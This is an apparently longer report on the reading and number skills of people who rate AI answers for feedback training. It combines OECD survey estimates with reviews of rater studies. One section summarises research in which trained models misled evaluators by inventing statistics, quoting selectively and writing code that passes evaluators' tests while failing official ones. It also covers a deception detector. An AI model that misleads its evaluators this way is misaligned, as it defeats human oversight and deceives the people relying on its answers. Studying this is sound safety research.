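On average across the OECD, 61% of adults aged 25 to 64 who did not finish high school have low literacy, compared with 30% of those whose education stopped at or soon after high school and 13% of graduates. These figures come from the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*. Among graduates, 16% have low literacy, low numeracy or both. So a group made up mostly of graduates should have a smaller share of people with low skills than the public, but it may still include some.

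The OECD also measured how well education alone identifies adults with low skills. Given one randomly chosen adult with low skills and one without, a statistical model using only their education identifies the low-skilled adult about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding their jobs, their parents' education, their language and other facts raises this to 78%. Education is the most useful single predictor in most countries, but it leads to many mistakes about individuals.

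Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics average 304 points in numeracy, compared with 285 for other graduates. Nearly all the people who build collections of attacks on AI models come from computing, so they are likely to be better with numbers than the average graduate.

In the United States, a degree has also become a less reliable sign of good reading. The University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) reports that people with a qualification above high school made up 43.0% of adults in 2023 and 20.8% of adults with low literacy. Overall, 27.0% of adults had low literacy. The rate among people with such a qualification is therefore

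20.8% × 27.0% / 43.0% = 13%.

The same calculation for 2012 gives 4.5%. Among people who had only finished high school, the rate rose from 19% to 32%. The test changed somewhat between the two rounds, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but AIR's *Highlights From the U.S. PIAAC Cycle 2 Results* also reports that literacy scores fell at every level of education between 2017 and 2023. (AIR, the American Institutes for Research, helped to release the US results.)

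### An estimate for Anthropic's red team

If raters had the same skills as other people with the same schooling, the share of them with low skills would be

expected low-skill share = Σ (share of raters at each education level × low-skill rate at that level).

This calculation is best suited to the red team that Anthropic hired in 2022, because all its members lived in the United States, where low-skill rates are available by level of schooling. It uses the survey's figure that 64.3% of them had a degree and treats the other 35.7% as high school graduates.

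The US rates for 2017 come from *Average literacy and numeracy scale scores and percentage distribution* (2019), a table from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency. It covers people aged 25 to 65. Among those with at least a bachelor's degree, 5% scored at Level 1 in literacy, and too few scored below it to give a reliable figure. Among those who had only finished high school, 29% scored at or below Level 1. The expected share of the red team with low literacy is then

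(0.643 × 5%) + (0.357 × 29%) = 3.2% + 10.4% ≈ 14%.

The table repeats the calculation for numeracy, and for literacy with the 2023 rates derived from the University of Hamburg's figures.

| Low skills in | Rate with a degree | Rate with high school only | Red team (estimate) | All US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, 2017 | 5% | 29% | 14% | 19% |
| Numeracy, 2017 | 11% | 42% | 22% | 29% |
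| Literacy, 2023 | 13% | 32% | 20% | 27% |

The 2023 rate for people with a degree is higher partly because it includes people with shorter qualifications, such as two-year associate's degrees, and partly because scores have fallen. The first two rows cover ages 25 to 65, and the last covers ages 16 to 65.

None of these estimates is directly comparable with the 37% of American adults who have low skills, because that figure includes people who are low in either literacy or numeracy. But in all three rows, the estimate for the red team is about three-quarters of the rate for US adults. If the same ratio holds for people who are low in either skill, about 27% of the red team would have low skills, compared with 37% of US adults.

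This gap is small for a group with about twice the usual share of graduates. The gap is also modest at the upper end of the scale. By the 2017 rates, about 55% of the red team would read at Level 3 or above, compared with 48% of US adults.

### How far to trust the estimate

The weakest part of the calculation is the survey behind it, because 209 of the 324 red-teamers didn't answer. At 2023 rates, the estimated share of red-teamers with low literacy would rise from 20% to 28%, about the same as for the public, if none of those 209 had a degree, and fall to 15% if they all did. The survey also had no category for people who left school early, but this matters much less. If five respondents had not finished high school, the estimate would rise by only about one percentage point.

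A bigger problem is that the red-teamers were not typical of people with the same schooling. They chose paid work that consisted of reading and typing, which people who find a page of text exhausting are unlikely to do. The estimate is therefore almost certainly too high.

Nobody has measured this effect, but it could easily be large. Suppose 20 of every 100 potential red-teamers have low literacy. If the job put off half of those 20 and nobody else, 10 of the remaining 90 would have low literacy, or 11%. If it put off 18 of them, 2 of the remaining 82 would, or about 2%. A figure between 2% and 11% seems much more plausible than 20%.

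Written tasks are less likely to exclude people who struggle with numbers than people who struggle to read. Even if nobody with low literacy had joined the red team, people with adequate literacy but low numeracy could have. By the rough estimates above, they would be about 7 of every 100 potential red-teamers (27 minus 20), or 9% of the 80 who remained. This group matters in the United States, where the OECD finds that weak numeracy is more common than weak literacy. A red-teamer in this group could spot an insult but miss an error in a drug dose or a loan calculation.

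### Why the method fails for OpenAI's raters

The formula works much less well for the InstructGPT raters. Of the 19 who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 were graduates. Based on the OECD's average rates of low literacy, 13% for graduates and 30% for non-graduates, the expected share with low literacy is (0.895 × 13%) + (0.105 × 30%), or about 15%, compared with 27% of all adults aged 25 to 64.

However, most of these raters came from countries outside the 2023 survey, and graduates' skills vary widely between countries. People in Finland who finished high school but have no degree average 288 points in literacy, a higher average than graduates have in 19 of the 31 countries and economies surveyed. Graduates in Chile average 249. If their scores vary as much as adults' scores do across the OECD, about a third of them have low literacy. Using rates like Chile's would more than double the estimated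 share of OpenAI's team with low literacy. There are no comparable rates for graduates in Bangladesh or the Philippines.

Even 15% seems too high, because OpenAI's screening test required written replies. A person at Level 1, who can find a stated fact on a short page, would have had very little chance of passing. The share of raters with low literacy in English was probably close to zero. Their numeracy is much harder to guess, because the published account of the screening doesn't mention a test of it.

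The survey also cannot show that everyone on the team had finished high school. None of the 19 respondents had left before finishing, but a sample this small can easily miss an uncommon group. If a fraction p of the people OpenAI hired this way had left school early, the chance of finding none among 19 random respondents would be (1 − p)^19, which falls to 5% when p is 14.6%. So the replies are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a share of up to about 15%. In the United States, 13% of adults have not finished high school, so the survey alone can't rule out that such people were as common among OpenAI's hires as among American adults.

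The survey covered nearly half of the team. If the team had included five early school leavers, the chance that 19 random replies would miss all five is about 3%, so there were probably no more than four. OpenAI's previous team also had no early school leavers among its 21 respondents. If nobody answered both surveys, combining them into one sample of 40 people lowers the upper limit on the share of early school leavers among OpenAI's hires from 15% to about 7%.

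All these limits assume that the respondents are a random sample of the raters. People self-conscious about their schooling may be less willing to fill in a form about it, even anonymously. But the screening test has a larger effect in the opposite direction, because someone who left school at 15 would have had to write as well as the graduates to get the job.

### Reading well in another language

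A low score in literacy can mean that a person reads poorly, or that they read well in a different language. The OECD tests people in their country's official language or, in some cases, in a widely spoken minority language. In the United States the test is in English, and NCES calls the bottom category "low English literacy". In the 2012 and 2014 results, that category included people who could not take part because of a language barrier.

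Some adults who don't speak the test language are well educated. Among people who took the doorstep interview in 2023, 91% were born abroad and 31% had some education beyond high school, a share that rose to more than half in Finland and the Netherlands. An engineer who has just moved to Helsinki and speaks no Finnish appears in the statistics with very low literacy, even if she reads technical reports in Arabic. Her numeracy score is also misleading, because the OECD estimates it from her background instead of testing her.

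Language accounts for much more of adults' low skills in some countries than in others. In countries including Austria, Estonia and Singapore, more than a quarter of adults with low skills are low only in literacy, and the OECD suspects that many of them are fluent in another language. In the United States, about 50% of people whose native language is not English have low English literacy, by a calculation from the University of Hamburg's figures, compared with about 22% of native speakers.

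Raters may also have been tested in a different language from the adults they are compared with. A Bangladeshi who passed OpenAI's screening test showed that she could write well in English, which may have been her second or third language. If the OECD tested adults in Bangladesh, it would presumably test them in Bengali. OpenAI's test didn't measure how well she reads Bengali, and the national results would be little guide to her English.

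In the United States, 69% of adults with low literacy are native English speakers, so translating rating tasks would help fewer than a third of them.

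## What it takes to judge an AI answer

Rating AI answers is demanding even in a person's first language. OpenAI's instructions to its InstructGPT raters show what the work involves.

### A rating task, step by step

The rater first read a user's request. It could be as simple as "Write a story about a wise frog", or a puzzle, such as a series of film reviews labelled by mood with the last label missing. Half the requests in the ranking data were no longer than 64 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 50 words. A quarter were longer than 203 tokens, or about 150 words, and the longest was about 1,500 words.

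The rater then judged each answer separately. Besides the overall quality score, Ouyang and colleagues list 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer expressed a moral judgment. A rater who scored nine answers and answered all 11 questions about each would make 9 × 12 = 108 judgments. After that, the answers appeared together for the rater to rank.

The OECD's survey contains no task like this one, so the levels in the table are a judgment based on comparing each step with the OECD's descriptions of its levels.

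| Step | What the rater has to do | Level it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Work out what the user wanted, even if they asked for it badly | Literacy 1 or 2 for a short question, 3 if a long article comes with it |
| Read the answers | Get through four to nine texts on the same subject | Literacy 2 if they are short, 3 if they are long |
| Hold them in mind | Remember which answer made which claim, and notice conflicts | Literacy 3 |
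| Check facts and figures | Spot invented details, false premises and wrong numbers | Literacy 3 and numeracy 2 or 3, or numeracy 4 if a claim rests on a set of data |
| Apply the instructions | Weigh helpfulness against truth and harm | Literacy 3 or 4 |
| Choose | Put the answers in order | Literacy 1, if the other steps have gone well |

Checking facts can take knowledge as well as reading skill. One of OpenAI's examples is the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" She never did, and under the instructions, a good answer rejects the premise rather than calling the reason unclear. A rater who doesn't know the facts could easily mistake the vaguer answer for the more careful one.

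The rule for trade-offs is probably the hardest part to apply. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. But raters were supposed to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application. Suppose someone asks how to start a vegetable garden. One answer gives a month-by-month plan but gets the date for sowing carrots wrong by a week, while the other is accurate but only recommends asking at a garden centre. The rater should prefer the plan, but one who remembers only that truthfulness comes first will choose the other answer. If the question were about coming off a heart medicine and the detailed answer got the timing wrong by a week, the rater should prefer the cautious answer.

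If a full rating task needs Level 3 reading, about 43% of adults in the participating OECD countries read well enough to do it. Another 31% are at Level 2 and could probably manage when the answers are short. These shares are rough, partly because the OECD doesn't test whether people can keep concentrating over dozens of comparisons. They also hold only if raters do the task properly instead of skimming.

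Agreement between raters doesn't reveal whether they did. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them its screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. If every comparison had a right answer, and each rater independently found it with probability p, two raters would agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If raters choosing between two answers made mistakes independently, agreement of 72.6% would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. But raters can also agree because they share a shortcut. If they all chose the longer answer, they would agree 100% of the time, however often it was wrong.

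### Two descriptions of one risk

Suppose a user asks how well a drug prevents a rare kind of stroke. According to answer A, the drug halves the risk. According to answer B, it reduces the risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The answers agree, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to see it.

The reader first has to notice that both numbers in B are out of 10,000, so that 2 and 1 can be compared directly. Dividing the new risk by the old one gives

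(1/10,000) ÷ (2/10,000) = 1/2,

which is what "halved" means. The reader also has to resist the impression that A describes a more powerful drug, since "halved" sounds like a lot and 1 in 10,000 sounds like almost nothing.

Subtracting instead of dividing gives the part that A leaves out:

2/10,000 − 1/10,000 = 1/10,000.

So 10,000 people would have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a stroke. If the risk had started at 20%, halving it would bring it to 10%, and only ten people would have to take the drug for one to benefit. Answer A would be true in both cases. The two answers are consistent, but B is more useful to someone deciding whether to put up with side effects.

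Small changes to the wording make the comparison harder. Risks of 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 are equal, but a reader who compares only the 2 and the 1 may think the risk has halved. A fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 cuts the risk by three-quarters. Written as percentages, the original 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 become 0.02% and 0.01%, and the reader has to keep track of zeros.

None of these sums is much harder than working out change from $20, a Level 1 task. The harder part is knowing which sum to do and seeing that "halved" has no starting point, which seems closer to Level 2 or 3. More than half of adults in the OECD's survey score at Level 2 or below in numeracy.

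A rater who thinks the answers conflict may mark one as made up and rank it last, although both are correct. Even a rater who does all the arithmetic knows only that A and B agree, and has to look up the risk to find out whether it is 2 in 10,000.

### How educated raters go wrong

People who read well for a living also make serious mistakes when judging AI answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 native English speakers through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each task had a long passage, a question about it and two possible answers. A model chose one answer and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide whether that answer was right. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering did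 a similar task with computer programs, with ten minutes for each program and the option to write and run tests.

The evaluators judged models from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

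| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, yet evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

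The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540), so laziness does not explain the rise in errors. The error rate went up for at least 71% of evaluators in every condition, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of an imitation of human approval. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less when they were wrong, so the flawed reward probably caused the other models to mislead people.

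After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

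In the pilot study, the student programmers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote while failing most of the official ones. The code was also more tangled, so the students found the logic harder to follow and relied even more on their tests.

The time limit accounts for some of these errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words. Finishing one in three minutes would require reading more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal speed, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. Real raters are often in a hurry too. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use votes from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on each.

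The experiment did not compare stronger and weaker readers, so it did not measure how much worse someone with low literacy would have done. The difference might be smaller than expected, because a teacher with no time to read the passage and a person who finds it too hard both have only the model's argument to go on. The models were small ones from 2023, so the exact error rates are also a poor guide to current systems.

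Style can also mislead raters. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering. They also cite a study in which a model's answers became longer and worse after researchers trained it on upvotes from a question-and-answer site. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to mark down overly long or rambling answers, but raters can follow that instruction only if they can tell padding from useful detail.

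Readers also miss corrections in the answers they read. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 crowdworkers, speaking English, German or Chinese, read AI answers to students' requests for study materials. Each request contained a false statement. Some answers plainly called it false, others only hinted at a problem, and some praised or confirmed it. Participants rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading the answer. To hide the experiment's purpose, the researchers said they were testing the quality of the model's suggestions and asked participants to list three search terms they would use.

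When the answer only hinted at the error, 28.7% of English speakers' ratings afterwards marked the false statement as inaccurate. When the answer called it false outright, the share rose to 46.7%. German speakers' results were almost the same (28.6% and 43.8%). Even after an explicit correction, then, more than half the ratings in both groups did not mark the statement as inaccurate. Among Chinese speakers, the only answers that clearly corrected beliefs were those that first affirmed the statement and then hinted at a problem. The researchers do not have a firm explanation for this.

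Length probably played a part, since answers to such requests averaged 46.7 lines and the correction took up only two or three. The participants were also looking for search terms, so the experiment shows what people miss when they are reading for something else. But many of these crowdworkers are experienced at rating AI answers, and a rater judging tone and completeness could miss a correction in the same way.

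### Experts who disagree with each other

Hiring specialists solves some of these problems, but specialists also reach a point where they can't agree on which answer is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

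Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were solid more than it changed those opinions.

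Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from the clearest cases, pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal as the better one 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance.

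Both human figures come from comparisons chosen because one expert saw a large difference between the proposals, so they overstate how often experts agree on ordinary comparisons. The labels are opinions, so a model whose choice differs from a label isn't necessarily wrong about which proposal would lead to better research.

Time may also have limited the researchers, who had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that this allowed about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that it was enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter also objected that the model had done very little reasoning and apparently could not search the web.

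Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had a model sort the reasons into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
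| They expected different results, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| They weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

The first three rows add up to 28%, and a clearer text or a second reading might settle most of those disagreements. About one in six arose because a professional, working in their own field at professional rates, had misread the text. But disagreements over expected results or over what matters account for 44%, and more careful reading would not remove them.

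Expert judgment is much easier to test when an experiment can show whether it was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, which involved designing experiments and using the results to decide what to try next. A separate AI agent wrote the code for the models so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

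TASTE and TasteVal measure different skills, one in choosing a project and the other in carrying it out. But they suggest that human judges are hardest to replace on questions whose answers nobody can check, which are also the questions human experts disagree on most.

### What better wording and layout can fix

A task can be hard because its subject is difficult or badly presented. One way to tell is to rewrite the text without changing its claims and see whether people do better. *Pushback in a Haystack* comes close to this by testing the same false statements with both hinted and plain corrections. Among English speakers, plain corrections raised the share of ratings that marked the statement as inaccurate by 18 percentage points. Even with plain corrections, 53% of ratings did not mark it as inaccurate, perhaps because the subject was difficult, the answer was long or readers trusted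 what they already believed.

A developer can also reword the questions it asks raters. OpenAI at first asked its InstructGPT raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone might use the answer. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These are easier to answer, but they could miss other harmful answers, such as one that talks someone out of seeing a doctor.

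The stroke drug example could be put more plainly as "Out of 10,000 people who take this drug, one avoids a stroke because of it." The reader then doesn't have to divide or subtract. A grid of 10,000 dots with two coloured in, beside a second grid of the same size with one coloured in, would show both that the risk has halved and that it was tiny to begin with. A bar chart with one bar half as tall as the other would show only the halving, and could mislead a reader more than the original wording did. Neither the sentence nor the grids would help a rater find out whether the numbers are true.

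Layout can reduce how much raters have to remember. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes DxHF, a system that breaks two answers into short claims and lists them side by side. Lines connect claims on the same point, and claims that matter less to the request appear fainter. With the stroke drug, "halves the risk" would appear opposite "from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000", so the rater would at least know to compare them.

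Shi gives no figures for how much DxHF improves raters' judgments. One weakness is that a language model extracts the claims and decides which are relevant. If it leaves out a warning about side effects that only one answer gave, the rater may never learn of the difference. Raters can switch back to the full text, but those who find it hard to read have the most reason not to. Having the text read aloud would spare them the reading, but they would still have to compare and check the claims.

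AI can also help by criticising an answer before a person judges it. Wen and colleagues list several ways to do this: one model writes a critique, two models debate, or a model writes tests for a program. They warn that researchers have seldom tried these aids on the subtle, misleading errors that raters most need help with.

They tested an automatic detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. In earlier work, researchers had deliberately trained a model to write faulty programs, and the detector scored a faulty program higher than a sound one 99.3% of the time. But on the models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training, it did little better than guessing.

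Developers can also try to improve the answer itself. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that models challenged false statements more often and more plainly when they were made to begin their replies with "Wait a minute", a technique from earlier work. Some models also began to challenge true statements. A rater would easily notice these objections, but would still have to know enough to tell which were justified.

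A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right may also be unable to tell whether an AI-written critique of it is right. A critique is most useful when it points to something easy to check, such as a sum or a line in the source. But in the reading experiment, the model misled some evaluators by selectively quoting real lines from the passage, even though they had the passage in front of them. To catch this, a reader has to find the quoted line and understand the text around it.

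## Whose values feedback training captures

If well-educated people judge AI answers, models may learn to give the answers that well-educated people like. This argument has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Raters have more schooling and better reading and number skills than the public.
2. People with more schooling or skill prefer different answers from people with less.
3. Training passes the raters' preferences on to the model.
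4. The developer's own decisions don't override those preferences.

The claim about raters is well supported for schooling, even in projects that tried to recruit a wider range of people. *PRISM-X* (2026), which went back to 530 of PRISM's participants to study models tuned to individual users, reports that both the original group and the smaller one lean towards people with degrees. The claim is less certain for skill, because nobody has tested the raters' skills. The other three premises are harder to establish.

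### Whether schooling changes which answers people like

People want different things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues estimate that even the most popular model in PRISM would be an American participant's first choice out of four only 45% of the time. Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about how much it matters that a model fits their values, with scores spread widely around an average of 54. When seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists, they disagreed about which answers were good, so the differences don't come only from asking about different subjects.

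Zhang and colleagues found similar variety in their survey of 15,000 people. They had Meta's Llama model answer everyday requests from the standpoint of different values, then picked three of its answers to each request. Some answers stressed religion, family and authority, while others stressed reason and individual choice. A separate set contrasted economic and physical security with self-expression and tolerance. People's choices ranged across both scales within each of the five countries but differed little between countries. The sample matched each country's population on education, but the main results compare countries rather than levels of schooling.

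The most direct evidence on schooling comes from *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, a reanalysis of PRISM by Li, Fang and colleagues (2025). They checked how often each of nine publicly available reward models agreed with participants about which of two answers was better. They then calculated the agreement rate for each group of participants and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

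| Participants grouped by | Gap in agreement, in percentage points (lowest to highest of the nine models) | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |

Education has one of the weaker effects. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because the people who supply preference data are spread fairly evenly across education levels. That seems to conflict with what is known about raters, most of whom have degrees. Schooling may matter less than religion for what people like to read. PRISM may also contain too few people with little schooling to show a difference.

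English proficiency is the table's closest measure of reading skill, and its gaps are larger. But participants assessed their own English, and all had to be fluent enough to take part. The group reporting weak English must therefore be small, and small groups can have extreme averages by chance. One reward model's gap of 8.4 points was not statistically significant. A reward model can also fit a group badly because the group's members score erratically, rather than because their values differ.

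Other studies point to small differences or none. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed which tweets people labelled as sexist. Raters with bachelor's degrees did not differ significantly from those with master's degrees. This comparison is of limited use here because it leaves out people who never went to college. The odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white rater, but 92% of the variation in labels came from the tweets.

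The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each. In one dilemma, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team wonders whether to admit it. The researchers counted how often each group chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled option. Men and women differed by at most two percentage points on every trait, and Americans and people from England by at most four. The largest gap between age groups was six points, with the youngest raters choosing the empathetic option 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41% of the time.

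This is good evidence that a rater's age, gender or nationality often matters little, at least between the United States and England, where most of the raters lived. The published breakdown doesn't include education. It also averages over hundreds of dilemmas, which can hide disagreement. For example, if graduates would comfort a friend but not a colleague, and non-graduates the reverse, both groups could choose the empathetic option half the time while disagreeing about every case.

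Nobody appears to have tested raters' literacy or numeracy and compared their preferences by score. The most obvious preferences to compare would be for the length and density of answers, since people who find reading tiring have good reason to want short ones. PRISM couldn't have detected this difference well, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. The answers in Zhang and colleagues' survey were two or three sentences long. Keeping answers short made the task easier and stopped length from dominating the ratings, but it also removed much of the variation that might have shown how strong and weak readers' preferences differ.

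### How a missing group changes the result

Suppose a group makes up 30% of adults but only 3% of raters. Its members prefer answer B to answer A 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 60% of the time. The share of comparisons that A wins is then

among raters: (0.97 × 60%) + (0.03 × 20%) = 58.8%

among all adults: (0.70 × 60%) + (0.30 × 20%) = 48%.

The raters favour A, although the public would narrowly favour B. A reward model trained on the raters' choices gives A the higher score, and further training can exaggerate the difference. If β, the weight on the drift penalty, were 0.1, the idealised two-answer model from earlier would end up giving A 97% of the time. If the raters had shared the public's preferences, it would give A 31% of the time.

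The public would choose differently from the raters only if the missing group is large and strongly disagrees with them. If it were less than a quarter of adults, A would win in the population too. At 30% of adults, the group has to prefer B more than 73% of the time. The gaps that Li and colleagues found for education are much smaller, although they measure something slightly different. If the group preferred A 54% of the time instead of 60%, A would still win 58.2% of comparisons among all adults, compared with 59.8% among raters.

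The average gap between two groups can be small even when they differ widely on one question. If they agree on nine questions out of ten and differ by 60 points on the tenth, the average gap is six points. Leaving out one group would do no harm on the first nine questions but could reverse the answer on the tenth. So it matters which questions divide people by schooling, and the published averages don't identify them.

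### What tests of trained models have found

Early tests compared models' answers with opinion polls, as Santurkar and colleagues did in 2023 using American political surveys. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that such studies mostly relied on multiple-choice questions, and their own results give a reason to distrust models' answers to questionnaires. All 25 models they tested rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas on which people disagreed.

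According to Li and colleagues, Ryan and colleagues compared language models before and after training on human preferences in 2024, and found that the training had affected performance unequally for people in different places. This is a better design because it helps separate the effect of preference training from the effects of everything that came before it. But the finding concerns geography, and countries can differ in far more than years of schooling.

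*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) measured how far labels from GPT-4 and Claude were from those of individual people. People's characteristics, including education, explained very little of the distance. This is evidence against the view that training tied those models closely to the tastes of graduates. If it had, graduates' labels should have been noticeably closer to the models' labels.

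In an experiment closer to the worked example, Kirk and colleagues took the model that a random sample of PRISM's American participants rated highest on average, then checked how well it suited other people. A sample of 100 men usually chose a model that suited the population less well than the one chosen by 100 people drawn from everyone. Samples of 100 white participants chose models that looked slightly better for the population as a whole but were worse for people who weren't white. Kirk and colleagues compared finished models instead of training one, and they didn't include a sample selected by education.

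Zhang and colleagues found a wider mismatch, but it isn't clear that raters caused it. They tested 21 models on the requests from their survey. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the models' range of answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a secular reply might be that healing takes time, but many people would prefer one that mentions their faith.

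That 41% probably overstates the mismatch for users. Participants also saw an ordinary answer from the same Llama model alongside the three picked for their values. They chose the ordinary answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of the main analysis because the ordinary answer usually leaned secular or towards self-expression and would have given those values an extra option. This is reasonable for measuring people's values, but it excludes many cases in which people were happy with what a model normally writes.

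Part of the problem arises before any rater sees an answer. When Zhang and colleagues had models independently produce four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of these sets included a traditional answer, so a rater who wanted one usually had none to choose. In the worked example, if everyone were shown two versions of A, recruiting more people who prefer B wouldn't help.

The text that models learn from before feedback training is another possible cause. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models from the Llama and Qwen families with people who had labelled posts as hateful, violent or offensive. All four models diverged consistently from raters in sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues suspect that the original training text caused this, because the pattern was the same in models of different sizes and from different developers. But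 all four were later trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the original text from that of the later training.

Models narrow the range of human opinion, as the worked example predicts. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas, when people were evenly divided, a model gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average when asked the same question repeatedly. Ten models from different families agreed with one another more than 83% of the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one option, which explains why they didn't hedge but not why so many chose the same one.

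None of these studies isolates the effect of raters' schooling. A clean test would train two copies of a model on the same questions and candidate answers, one using graduates' choices and the other using the choices of people who left school early. If the copies behaved alike, the argument that raters' schooling shapes the model would fail.

### How developers override raters

Raters' preferences pass through several filters before they reach a model, and hiring is the first. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues looked for candidates who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time, both when ranking answers and when flagging sensitive text. The cutoff was soft, so someone slightly below it could still get the job.

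Some such check is sensible, because a candidate who ranks answers at random will also disagree with the researchers. But a test of agreement can't tell carelessness from a difference in values. Suppose that the test has 20 questions and a candidate must match the researchers on 15. Candidates who share the researchers' outlook match them 80% of the time on each question, while careful candidates with a different outlook match them 65% of the time. About 80% of those who share the outlook will pass, compared with 25% of the others. If the others were 30% of applicants, they would be only 12% of those hired. (OpenAI hasn't published the length of its test, so these numbers only illustrate how such a cutoff works.)

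Once raters are hired, the developer's instructions and rulebook settle many disputes in advance, and when an AI gives the feedback, there is no human rater to object. A rater's taste has the most influence where these documents give no guidance, such as on whether a joke is welcome or how warmly to greet someone.

A developer can also change the raters' choices after collecting them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, built a tool that identifies features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In votes from LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena), refusing a request cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often voted for toxic content over a refusal. The researchers overruled such votes, with good reason, by reversing the labels on harmful examples of this kind and retraining a reward model. The retrained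 model did 37% better on a safety test, with no loss in overall performance.

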